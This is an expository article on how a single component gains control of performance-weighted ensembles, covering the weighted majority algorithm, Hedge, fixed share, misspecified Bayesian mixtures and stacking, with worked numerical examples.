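# How One Component Can Take Control of a Performance-Weighted Ensemble

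## What a performance-weighted ensemble is and what it means to control one

A performance-weighted ensemble is a prediction system that combines the outputs of several components and weights each one by how well it has performed. The components may be human forecasters, statistical models, rival hypotheses about how some data arose, or parts of a single neural network. Designers build such systems because they rarely know in advance which component to trust, while records of past performance accumulate and are easy to use. As a side effect, one component can gain so much weight that it determines the whole system's output.

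### Predict, observe, reweight

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012), a survey of one large family of these systems, opens with an example about predicting a stock's price. Each morning a forecaster predicts whether the price will go up or down, and loses a dollar if wrong. The forecaster first hears predictions from a group of experts, who may be copying one another and may know nothing about stocks. Every expert starts with the same weight. The forecaster makes a prediction from the experts' weighted predictions, sees what the price does, and cuts the weight of each expert who was wrong. The process repeats the next morning with the new weights.

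The dollar in this story is the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Other systems use the squared distance between forecast and outcome, or the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a component gave to what happened. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so we can divide each weight by the total to get the component's weight share.

Shares are a poor unit near 0 and 1. When a component's share rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it gains less than a hundredth, but its rivals' combined weight relative to its own falls about tenfold. Its odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the odds converts them to bits, where each extra bit doubles the odds, so the component goes from about 6.6 bits to about 10. Bits suit the loop because they turn multiplication into addition. If a mistake halves a component's weight, the component loses one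 bit against every rival that got the round right, whatever the weights were before. A component that starts at odds of 1:1,000 against a rival must outperform it by about 10 bits to reach equal weight.

### From weights to an output

The simplest way to use the weights is to take a weighted average of the forecasts. If three components have weights of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, and their forecasts for rain are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the ensemble's forecast is 0.617. Forecasters call this linear pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses it alongside logarithmic pooling, which averages the log-odds of the forecasts instead of the probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence.

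The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool changes which components have influence. Suppose the two larger components both report 0.5 and the smallest reports 0.0001. The linear pool gives about 0.41. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.15, because the smallest component's report amounts to more than 13 bits, and even a 0.19 share of that is a lot. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes the limiting case, in which a component with any weight at all forces the logarithmic pool to zero by reporting a probability of exactly zero. This gives the component a veto, which no component has in a linear pool.

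A weighted vote combines answers instead of numbers. The system adds up the weights of the components that gave each answer, then outputs the answer with the largest total or the one whose total passes a set quota. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) applies the quota version to panels of language models, with a system that adjusts the models' voting weights after each response.

A system can also draw one component at random, with probability equal to its share, and use that component's output. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the standard algorithm of this kind, called Hedge, whose expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the components' losses. In the stock example, if three quarters of the weight is on "up", the randomised forecaster outputs "up" with probability 3/4. Lee and colleagues point out that drawing an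 outcome from a linear pool is equivalent to drawing a component by weight and then drawing an outcome from that component's forecast. Social choice theorists call this arrangement a random dictatorship. A component with a share of 0.51 then determines the output alone in about half the rounds and has no influence in the others.

Finally, a system may rank the components and use only the top few. Many current language models do this inside their layers, where a learned part called a router scores small subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or fragment of a word). *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer. The other 120 contribute nothing to that token. Selection also increases the shares of the remaining components when they are rescaled to sum to one. If three components have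 shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the system keeps the top two, the largest share rises to 0.53.

### Weight share and control

A component controls the ensemble's output when changing its own output changes the ensemble's, whatever the others output. In a weighted vote between two answers with the earlier shares of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, the first component's answer is always the ensemble's answer, even when both others choose the opposite. If the first component's share is 0.11 lower, at 0.40, and the others have 0.35 and 0.25, any two components can outvote the third. No component then decides alone, and the one with 0.25 has as much influence on the result as the one with 0.40.

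The same weight of 0.51 gives a component less control when the ensemble averages its forecasts. The first component determines about half of the average, and any other component with some weight can shift it. Control is a useful idea here only when someone acts on the average by comparing it with a threshold. For example, a user might take an umbrella whenever the average forecast is above 0.5. The component with weight 0.51 can force either decision, but only by reporting certainty or near-certainty. A report of 1 keeps the average at 0.51 or higher, and a report of 0 keeps it at 0.49 or lower. If it reports 0.9, the others can still pull the average down to 0.46 by reporting 0. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, the large component can no longer force the user to take an umbrella, but even the component with weight 0.19 can prevent it, because its report of 0 limits the average to 0.81.

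All this assumes that outputs have a minimum and a maximum. Without those limits, a component's share hardly matters. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies training runs in which many machines each propose an update and a server averages the proposals. It proves that a single faulty or hostile machine can make the average equal any value, provided its weight is not zero. For example, if a component has a share of 0.01 and the others average 10, it can make the ensemble output 50 by submitting 4,010. Calculating that number requires knowing what the others submitted, and the paper assumes the attacker does.

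The effective number of components, a common summary of how concentrated a set of weights is, misses most of this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so five equal components score 5 and a single component with all the weight scores 1. Shares of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19 score about 2.6, and shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 score about 2.9. Both scores suggest nearly three components, but in the first ensemble the component with 0.51 decides every vote and the other two cannot change the result.

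Political scientists met this difficulty with parliaments, where they use the same formula to count parties by their share of the seats. Dumont and Caulier (2005), in *The "Effective Number of Relevant Parties"*, keep the formula but replace the shares with a measure of voting power. They list every winning combination of parties, count how often each party is a swing (a member whose departure would turn the win into a loss), and divide each party's count by the total. When one party has a majority, it is the only swing, so the corrected number drops to 1. The first two rows below apply their method to the shares used above, and the other two are cases from their paper.

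| Shares | Effective number | One over the largest share | Effective number by voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.30, 0.19 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.53, 0.15, three of 0.10, 0.02 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.48, 0.32, twenty of 0.01 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 1.004 |

In the last row, no member holds a majority of the weight, but the leader still comes close to deciding every outcome. It wins with any three of the twenty small members, while the runner-up needs nineteen.

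That result assumes that the other components vote independently, each as if tossing a fair coin. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces this probabilistic version of the measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. But components of an ensemble often share training data and make the same mistakes. If the twenty small members in the last row all copied the runner-up, the bloc would hold 0.52 of the weight and the leader would lose every disputed vote. Power is also sometimes nearly proportional to weight. Felsenthal and Machover credit the first warning against equating the two to Luther Martin, a Maryland politician who feared in 1788 that the large states would dominate the US House of Representatives. For the thirteen states Martin had in mind, however, power was almost exactly proportional to weight. The gap between power and share of the weight is widest when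 a few components have large and unequal weights, which reweighting tends to produce.

### Disagreement and stakes

Control makes no difference in a round where every component gives the same answer. Yoon and colleagues measured something close to this inside a language model. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, replaced the eight experts the router had picked in the final expert layer with each of 32 other sets of eight. They then measured the probability each set gave to the token that actually came next. On 79% of tokens, the alternatives gave that token a high probability and the choice of set hardly mattered, with the router's set giving 99.6% and the best set 99.8%. On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives averaged 50% or less, the router's set gave 40.2% and the best set 60.6%. The 60.6% is partly luck, because the best of the 33 sets was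 chosen after seeing the results. But the router's set came first on only 0.8% of those tokens, whereas a set chosen at random would have come first on about 3%.

When an ensemble averages its members' forecasts, the benefit of their disagreement can be calculated exactly. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), on ensembles of AI forecasters, uses an identity from 1994 under which the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus the spread of their forecasts around the average. Suppose three equally weighted members forecast probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that then happens. Their squared errors average 0.22, the spread is 0.06, and the ensemble's squared error is 0.16. The identity also holds with unequal shares, as long as every term uses the same shares. As one component's share approaches 1, the spread approaches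 zero and the ensemble's error approaches that component's error. An operator can watch for this before any outcome is known, because disagreement, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) defines it, does not depend on the right answer.

The stock forecaster loses a dollar for each wrong call, so the weights depend on the number of mistakes, not the amount at stake. If a user of the forecasts bets $1 on 99 days and $1,000 on one, an expert who is wrong on five days, including the big one, costs the user $1,004. That expert still ends up with a much larger weight than one who makes twenty mistakes, all on $1 days, and costs the user $20. A designer can scale the loss by the size of the bet, but this helps only after the big bet, because the weights used that day reflect only earlier rounds.

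### Three routes to dominance

Sometimes one component should control the ensemble because it is much more accurate than the others. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates Nitzan and Paroush's result that, when components err independently on questions with two possible answers, the best voting weight for each component is the log-odds that it is right. If three components have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are 3.17, 1.22 and 1.22 bits. The first outweighs the other two combined, so it controls the best possible vote, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% if all three counted equally. If the first component's accuracy were 0.8, its weight would fall to 2 bits, less than the others' combined 2.44. The best vote would then be a simple majority, which is right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the first component alone.

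Being the best component does not by itself justify deciding alone. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives a five-member case in which weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9 do better than following one expert. Liu and Etesami object to standard reweighting methods because the methods' guarantees are about converging to the single best expert, even where a committee would have done better.

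A component can also become dominant by accident. Among 1,024 components that guess at random on yes-or-no questions, one will on average get the first ten right. If each mistake halves a component's weight, that lucky guesser leads a typical guesser by 5 bits, or 32 to 1, and leads a component that is right 70% of the time by about 3 bits. If the ensemble scores every component in every round, the better component gains 0.2 bits a round on average and catches up after about fifteen more rounds. The lucky component's lead lasts longer when a system learns only from the components it uses. Yoon and colleagues describe this feedback in language models, where training scores the experts that the router picked but doesn't measure how the others would have done on the same token. Training then refines the router's early pattern of choices without showing whether a different pattern would work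 better.

The remaining route is strategic behaviour, in which a component chooses its outputs for their effect on its weight or on the ensemble's decisions. The easiest way for it to gain weight is to be accurate. The loop sets weights using only losses, so a strategic component gets the same weight as an honest one with the same record. Arora and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one that depends on the current weights, so it still holds when a component is strategic. But the guarantee only limits how far the ensemble's total loss over many rounds can exceed that of the best component, and a strategic component may need only one high-stakes round in which it holds more than half the weight.

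## Multiplicative weights: how fast a leader takes over

Multiplicative weights rules multiply each component's weight, after every round, by a factor that gets smaller as the component's loss gets larger. Because these factors compound, a component with a small but steady advantage can go from an equal share to almost all the weight within a few dozen rounds. A component that has led for a long time can also keep most of the weight well after its predictions have become the worst in the group.

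### The weighted majority algorithm

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions. Every component starts with a weight of 1. In each round the algorithm takes a weighted vote. If the winning answer is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every component that voted for it by a fixed number β (0 ≤ β < 1). If the answer is right, the weights stay the same.

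With β = 0, a single mistake can eliminate a component for good, so the algorithm can end up with no components left unless one of them never errs. With β = 1/2, a mistake at most halves a component's weight, and the algorithm's mistakes are still bounded. Whenever the algorithm errs, components with at least half the total weight were wrong, and halving their weights cuts the total by at least a quarter. If n components each start with weight 1, their total weight after the algorithm has made M mistakes is at most n × (3/4)^M. A component that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m. Since that weight cannot exceed the total, M is at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ n). If the best of ten components makes 20 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 56.

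Littlestone and Warmuth note that the same bound holds if the algorithm cuts the weights of wrong components in every round, including those where its own answer was right. This version lets a leader pull much further ahead. A component with more than half the weight decides every vote. If the algorithm updates only after its own mistakes, it therefore updates only when that component is wrong, and no update can increase the component's share. With β = 1/2 and equal starting weights, no share ever exceeds 2/3 under this rule, and one mistake that no rival makes brings the leader back to half or less. If the algorithm updates in every round, the leader gains whenever a rival errs and it does not, and its lead can grow without limit.

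### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced Hedge in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, using the example of a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been doing. In each round, every component has a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge's loss is the average of these, weighted by each component's share of the total weight. Hedge then multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.5, a loss of 1 cuts a weight to 61% of its value, and a loss of 0.2 cuts it to 90%. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) point out in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that the update is Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss and the learning rate is 1.

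Regret is the ensemble's total loss minus the total loss of the best single component in hindsight. With n components, equal starting weights and T rounds, Hedge's regret is never more than

ln n / η + ηT / 8.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at n. Each round multiplies W by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the components, weighted by share. If every component had the same loss h, this factor would be e^(−ηh). When the losses differ but still average h, the factor is larger, because the exponential function is convex. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the increase to a factor of e^(η²/8). (The 8 arises because numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and the inequality uses half the variance.) So if Hedge's total loss after T rounds is H,

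W ≤ n × e^(−ηH + η²T/8).

W is also at least the weight of the best component, e^(−ηL), where L is that component's total loss. Combining the two bounds on W and taking logarithms gives −ηL ≤ ln n − ηH + η²T/8. Rearranging and dividing by η gives the bound on H − L.

A higher learning rate reduces the first term, which accounts for the extra loss from having to find the best of n components, but increases the second, which accounts for the extra loss from reacting to each round's losses. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which applies Hedge to macroeconomic forecasting, gives the rate that balances them as √(8 ln n / T), which makes the bound √(T ln n / 2). For ten components and 500 rounds, the rate is 0.19 and the bound is 24, or about 0.05 a round. The bound per round approaches zero as T grows. Freund and Schapire report that, in general, no algorithm can improve on the square root by more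 than a constant factor.

The guarantee is relative to the best component, so Hedge may do poorly if every component does. It also limits only the total regret, so a regret of 24 could come from 24 consecutive rounds in which Hedge has the maximum loss and the best component has none.

### How a small advantage compounds

Since each weight is e^(−η × total loss), the ratio of two weights has a simple form:

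ln(weight of A / weight of B) = η × (total loss of B − total loss of A).

The ratio of two components' shares depends only on the gap between their total losses. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-component system in which the shares change only in rounds where the components disagree. If component A loses a little less than component B in every round, the gap grows steadily and the ratio grows exponentially.

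Suppose ten components start with equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. The leader loses 0.2 a round, and the other nine each lose 0.4. The log of the ratio between the leader's weight and any one rival's grows by 0.1 a round, so the ratio doubles about every seven rounds. After t rounds, the leader's share of the total weight is 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.1t)), which is 10% at the start, just over 50% after 22 rounds, 90% after 44 and 99% after 68.

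Adding rivals delays this only slightly, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 components instead of ten, the leader passes half the weight after 70 rounds and 99% after 116. The size of the advantage matters much more. If the leader were better by only 0.02 a round, it would need 220 rounds to pass half and 680 to pass 99%, even with just ten components.

The designer wants this concentration as long as the leader remains the best component. In the ten-component example, Hedge's regret levels off at 4.7, and nearly all of it comes from the early rounds. The general upper bound on regret at this learning rate is 35.9 over 500 rounds.

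### When the leader gets worse

If the leader starts losing 1.0 a round, the maximum, after round 68 while the others continue to lose 0.4, each bad round reduces the log of the ratio by 0.3, which undoes three good rounds. The log is 6.8 at that point, and the leader keeps more than half the weight until the log falls below ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes 16 rounds. If the leader had been ahead for 500 rounds, the log would be 50 and the majority would last 160 rounds. After the first 22 good rounds, every three more let the leader keep its majority through about one more bad round.

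During those 160 rounds the ensemble loses about 95 more than it would have by following any of the other nine. The cause could be innocent, such as a change in the market being forecast, or deliberate. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) proved in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* that a component that chooses when to lie can exploit the rule.

A higher learning rate does not speed up the recovery, because it builds and erodes the lead faster in the same proportion. After a 500-round lead, the leader keeps its majority for 148 rounds at a learning rate of 0.19 and 166 rounds at 5.

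The regret bound doesn't reveal the problem either. After the 160 bad rounds, the old leader's total loss is 260, and each other component's is 264. The old leader is still the best single component in hindsight, and Hedge's regret is only about 3. When all weights start equal, any component with a majority has the lowest total loss so far, so an ensemble can follow a component that has gone bad and still have low regret.

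*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) argues that a component that does badly early on cannot regain meaningful weight, even if it later becomes the best. In exact arithmetic it can, after a delay like the one above. In a program that stores shares as ordinary double-precision numbers, the claim becomes true once the rivals' shares round to zero, because multiplication can no longer increase them. This happens after about 7,500 rounds in the ten-component example.

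### Fixed share

Littlestone and Warmuth already had a partial remedy, a version of their algorithm that stops cutting a weight once it falls below a set fraction of the total. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed the method that became standard, called fixed share. After the usual update, the algorithm takes a fraction α of every component's share and divides the proceeds equally among all n of them:

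new share = (1 − α) × updated share + α/n.

Every component then has a weight of at least α/n, however badly it has performed. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), which uses the method to decide how much past data an investment strategy should consider, notes that setting α to zero gives Hedge.

With α = 0.01, the leader in the ten-component example passes half the weight after 25 rounds instead of 22. Its share then levels off at about 91%, where redistribution takes away as much each round as good performance adds, so leading for longer barely increases it. When the leader starts performing badly, it keeps its majority for 7 rounds, whether it had led for 68 rounds or 500. Over the 160 rounds after a 500-round lead, the ensemble loses about 5 more than the other nine would have, compared with 95 under Hedge.

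If one component is best throughout, fixed share keeps adding regret. In the example, 9% of the weight always stays with worse components, which adds 0.019 to the regret each round. After 500 rounds the regret is 13.7, compared with Hedge's 4.7. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound for this case adds (T − 1)/η × ln(1/(1 − α)) to the Hedge bound. Here the extra term is 10.0, close to the actual difference in regret of 9.0.

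The next table repeats the calculation for other values of α. The regret is for 500 rounds in which the leader stays best. The fourth column shows how many rounds the leader's majority would last if it then turned bad.

| α | Leader's highest share | Rounds to reach a majority | Rounds majority lasts after reversal | Regret over 500 steady rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | over 99.99% | 22 | 160 | 4.7 |
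| 0.001 | 99.1% | 23 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 25 | 7 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 28.9% | never | none | 71.8 |

Even an α of 0.001 shortens the recovery from 160 rounds to 15. Over 500 rounds, fixed share at this setting adds less than 1 unit of loss, compared with 90 for equal weights. A rival's recovery time depends on the logarithm of its minimum share, so making α ten times smaller adds only about eight rounds. An α of 0.1 prevents the leader from ever holding a majority, but the ensemble then gets little benefit from its best component.

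Herbster and Warmuth compare the method with the best sequence of components, which may use a different component in each stretch of rounds. With k switches among n components over ℓ rounds, the extra loss is of order k log n + k log(ℓ/k). This is roughly the information needed to specify when each switch happens and which component takes over. In the example with a 500-round lead and 160 bad rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' version of the bound implies that fixed share with α = 0.01 loses at most 73 more than the best sequence. It actually loses about 19 more, and Hedge loses about 99 more.

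Bousquet and Warmuth studied the case where the lead moves back and forth within a small group. Their algorithm redistributes weight according to the shares that components held in earlier rounds. Once it has identified a group of m frequent leaders, each switch adds about log m to the loss instead of log n. But a component that led and then failed also regains weight faster than a newcomer would gain it.

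Fixed share has also done well on real data. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used it to combine forecasts of how many hard drives of each model would fail in a given period. Every setting with α of at least 1/T beat the best single forecaster, by 394 to 420 log units on quarterly forecasts and by 518 to 527 on yearly ones. Following whichever forecaster had the best record so far, as Hedge does at a very high learning rate, scored worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 log units on quarterly forecasts and 408 on yearly ones. On the quarterly forecasts, fixed share also beat the best sequence with three switches, which gained 355 log units over the best single forecaster. No mixture can beat the sequence that picks the best component in every round, which gained 491, or 70 to 100 more than fixed share.

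The value of α can also vary over time. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) replaces the constant with a learned policy, a transformer that sets how much weight to share as the data arrive.

### Guarantees for changing environments

Ordinary regret can stay low while the ensemble follows a failed leader, so theorists have developed stricter measures. One is adaptive regret, the largest regret over any interval of consecutive rounds, so a good start cannot make up for a bad stretch later. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that fixed share, with η and α tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, has adaptive regret of at most √(τ/2 × ln(enτ)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For ten components and intervals of up to 160 rounds, this bound is about 26, whereas Hedge lost 95 more than the best component over such an interval in the example above.

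Fixed share needs this tuning in advance, when nobody knows how long a bad stretch will last. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) reviews methods that bound the regret for every interval length. The early ones needed a lot of computation. For example, a 2007 algorithm by Hazan and Seshadhri had to keep as many active components as there were rounds. The paper also proves that strongly adaptive methods have low discounted regret, which weights rounds differently and can be set to count recent losses more than old ones.

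An ensemble with a guarantee for every interval also has one against a changing sequence of components, because the sequence uses a single component between switches. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) uses this argument for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) extends such guarantees to a comparison sequence that may move a little in every round. It replaces that sequence with a random one that changes rarely and matches it on average, so designers can reuse any existing algorithm that handles occasional switches.

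It is harder to say how interval guarantees relate to this round-by-round comparison in general. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (June 2026) called the relationship unclear. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (September 2026) studies it and includes lower bounds for linear losses that the researchers developed with help from GPT-5.6 Pro.

These guarantees weaken as the interval gets shorter. For a single round and ten components, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 1.3, which is more than the maximum loss of 1. Fixed share can limit how long a failed leader stays in control, but the bound gives no protection in the first round after the leader fails.

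## Bayesian mixtures: when the posterior settles on one hypothesis

A Bayesian mixture is an ensemble whose components are hypotheses about how the data arise. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. Its weight is its prior probability before any data come in and its posterior probability afterward. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. As data accumulate, one hypothesis usually ends up with nearly all the weight, even when every hypothesis in the set is wrong.

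### Bayes' rule as multiplicative weights

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability p that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. With log loss, −ln p, that factor is p^η, so at a learning rate of 1 it is p, the same as in Bayes' rule. Suppose two hypotheses each start with a weight of 1/2 and put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4. If it rains, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling.

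Hedge's losses lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much weight a component can lose in one round. Log loss has no maximum, so a hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight and drops out of the mixture for good (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

### The log(1/w) bound

Let P(x) be the probability that one hypothesis gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and let w be its prior weight. The mixture's probability for x, M(x), is the sum of these products w × P(x) over all the hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so for any one hypothesis

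M(x) ≥ w × P(x).

A predictor's round-by-round probabilities multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so its total log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Taking logarithms therefore gives

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the hypothesis + log(1/w).

Sterkenburg uses this bound in discussing a mixture over all computable hypotheses, but it holds for any countable set of hypotheses and any sequence of data. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 6.9 nats (about 10 bits) over any number of rounds.

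Hedge's bound has a second term that grows with the number of rounds. The bound for a Bayesian mixture doesn't need this term, because the total weight shrinks in each round by a factor exactly equal to the probability the mixture gave to the outcome.

As with Hedge, the whole excess can fall in a single round. The bound also does not distinguish between hypotheses that have made identical predictions so far. Their odds stay at the prior odds, even if one of them will behave differently after some new event. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a case.

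### When the truth is in the set

If one of the hypotheses is the process that generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bound makes this plausible because the mixture's total loss can exceed the true hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, so its average extra loss per round must shrink towards zero.

A Bayesian mixture might contain three hypotheses about a fair coin, which put the probability of heads at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, the odds in favour of 0.5 over either alternative grow by a factor of more than 700 million. The 0.5 hypothesis then controls the mixture's output, which is the right result because the coin is fair.

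### When every hypothesis is wrong

A set of hypotheses is misspecified if it does not contain the process that generates the data. The usual measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average extra log loss per round from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. If the true probability of outcome x is p(x) and the hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

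D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Each round, the log odds of one hypothesis over another rise on average by the difference between their divergences. Any fixed difference therefore compounds, as a small advantage did under Hedge, and the posterior generally concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence.

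*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. Each model's KL divergence from the true distribution is half the squared distance between their means, which is 0.08 nats for the model with mean 3 and 0.18 for the one with mean 4. The log posterior odds therefore shift toward the model with mean 3 by an average of 0.1 nats per observation, and after 100 observations the odds in its favor are typically about 22,000 to 1.

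A blend would predict better than the nearest model alone. With a weight of about 0.62 on the model with mean 3 and 0.38 on the one with mean 4, the divergence falls from 0.08 to about 0.011. The posterior passes through weights like these only by chance as it converges on the nearest model.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study a case where no hypothesis is nearest. The coin is fair, and the two models, with equal priors, put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a divergence of 0.0204 nats. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so every toss moves the log odds by 0.405 in one direction or the other. The log odds after n tosses are

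0.405 × (heads − tails).

The log odds follow a random walk with no drift, so their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of n. After 1,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 32, which puts the log odds near 13. A posterior of 99% needs log odds of only 4.6, or a gap of 12. The gap is smaller than that only when the number of heads is between 495 and 505, so one model holds over 99% of the posterior with probability 0.728. After a million tosses, the probability is 0.991.

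The data contain no evidence for either model over the other, yet the output comes almost entirely from one of them. Chance determines which one, and because the walk has no drift, the other model can overtake it if the tosses continue.

The log(1/w) bound holds throughout. Each model has a prior of 1/2, so the mixture's total log loss is never more than 0.69 nats above that of the better model. But the bound is only relative to the individual models, both of which are bad. An equal blend of the two would forecast 0.5 every time, which is the correct probability. Over 1,000 tosses, the mixture loses about 16 nats more than this blend on average.

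Replacing the 0.4 model with one at 0.42 breaks the tie. The new model is less wrong and eventually wins. Its lead after 1,000 tosses averages 7.4 nats, but the standard deviation is about 11.5 nats, and in 14.8% of such datasets the worse model ends with a posterior above 99%. That chance stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write, "The method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, the better one dominates.

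Bayesian methods have long assigned suspiciously high probabilities to evolutionary trees. The first such analysis gave a tree of five great ape species a posterior of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. To see how this could happen, researchers simulated sequences from a known tree of four species whose sites evolve at different rates, then compared the possible trees using a model that assumes a single rate. The true tree is the least wrong under this model, so enough data will favor it. With 10,000 sites, though, the true tree had a posterior below 1% in 25.0% of the datasets, and a wrong tree had a posterior above 99% in 16.6%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

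One can defend Bayes' rule here by blaming the user, who left the true model out of the comparison. Yang and Zhu take this defense seriously and mention checks of whether any of the models fits. Such a check would work well for the coin. If the 0.6 model were true, 1,000 tosses would give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so a result near 500 would rule it out however high its posterior probability. But failing the check only shows that the user needs a better model. In biology, three decades of work have produced elaborate models that are still wrong, and Yang and Zhu do not think an inference method should be so sensitive to errors in the models.

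### Averaging and combining

In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) attributes the problem to what the posterior measures, which is the probability that a given hypothesis generated all the data, assuming that exactly one did. The weights stay spread out only while there are too few data to identify which one. Minka calls this "soft model selection".

The note illustrates the difference with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a hypothesis about where the class is. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so the mixture becomes less accurate. The same would happen with error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

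Minka's solution is to keep Bayes' rule but make each hypothesis a particular blend of the original models. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues pursued this idea in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. For the coin, the new hypotheses are all the weighted averages of 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior still concentrates, but on a blend with nearly equal weights, so neither model controls the forecast.

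This approach has a larger space to search, and the weights in the winning blend are no longer probabilities that a model is true. Yao and colleagues fitted blends of three regression models this way, estimating the weights and the models' parameters together. This took about 30 times as long as fitting the models separately and weighting them afterwards, and it predicted worse on their small samples of 4 to 50 observations.

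### Stacking

The faster method in that comparison, stacking, chooses the weights that would have made the blended forecast most accurate. For each observation i, the designer fits every model k to the rest of the data and records the probability p(i, k) it gives to the observation left out. The stacking weights are the ones that maximise

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ w(k) × p(i, k) ),

subject to being non-negative and summing to one. Because the weighted sum sits inside the logarithm, a model earns weight by improving the blend, including in places where the other models do badly.

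The coin models have no parameters to fit, so we can solve for the weights directly. If the observed frequency of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the best weights make the blend's forecast equal to that frequency. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, each model gets a weight of 0.5. With 510 heads, the 0.6 model gets a weight of 0.55, while its posterior probability is 0.9997.

Adding copies of a model also affects stacking less than Bayesian averaging. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the model with mean 4 to their eight candidates, Bayesian averaging shifted weight to that model and predicted worse, because each copy received its own share of the prior. Stacking was unaffected apart from numerical noise. Bayesian weights can also depend heavily on the width of a vague prior, even when the width hardly affects the fit. Widening such a prior on a model's parameter from a scale of 10 to 100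 divides that model's posterior odds by about ten.

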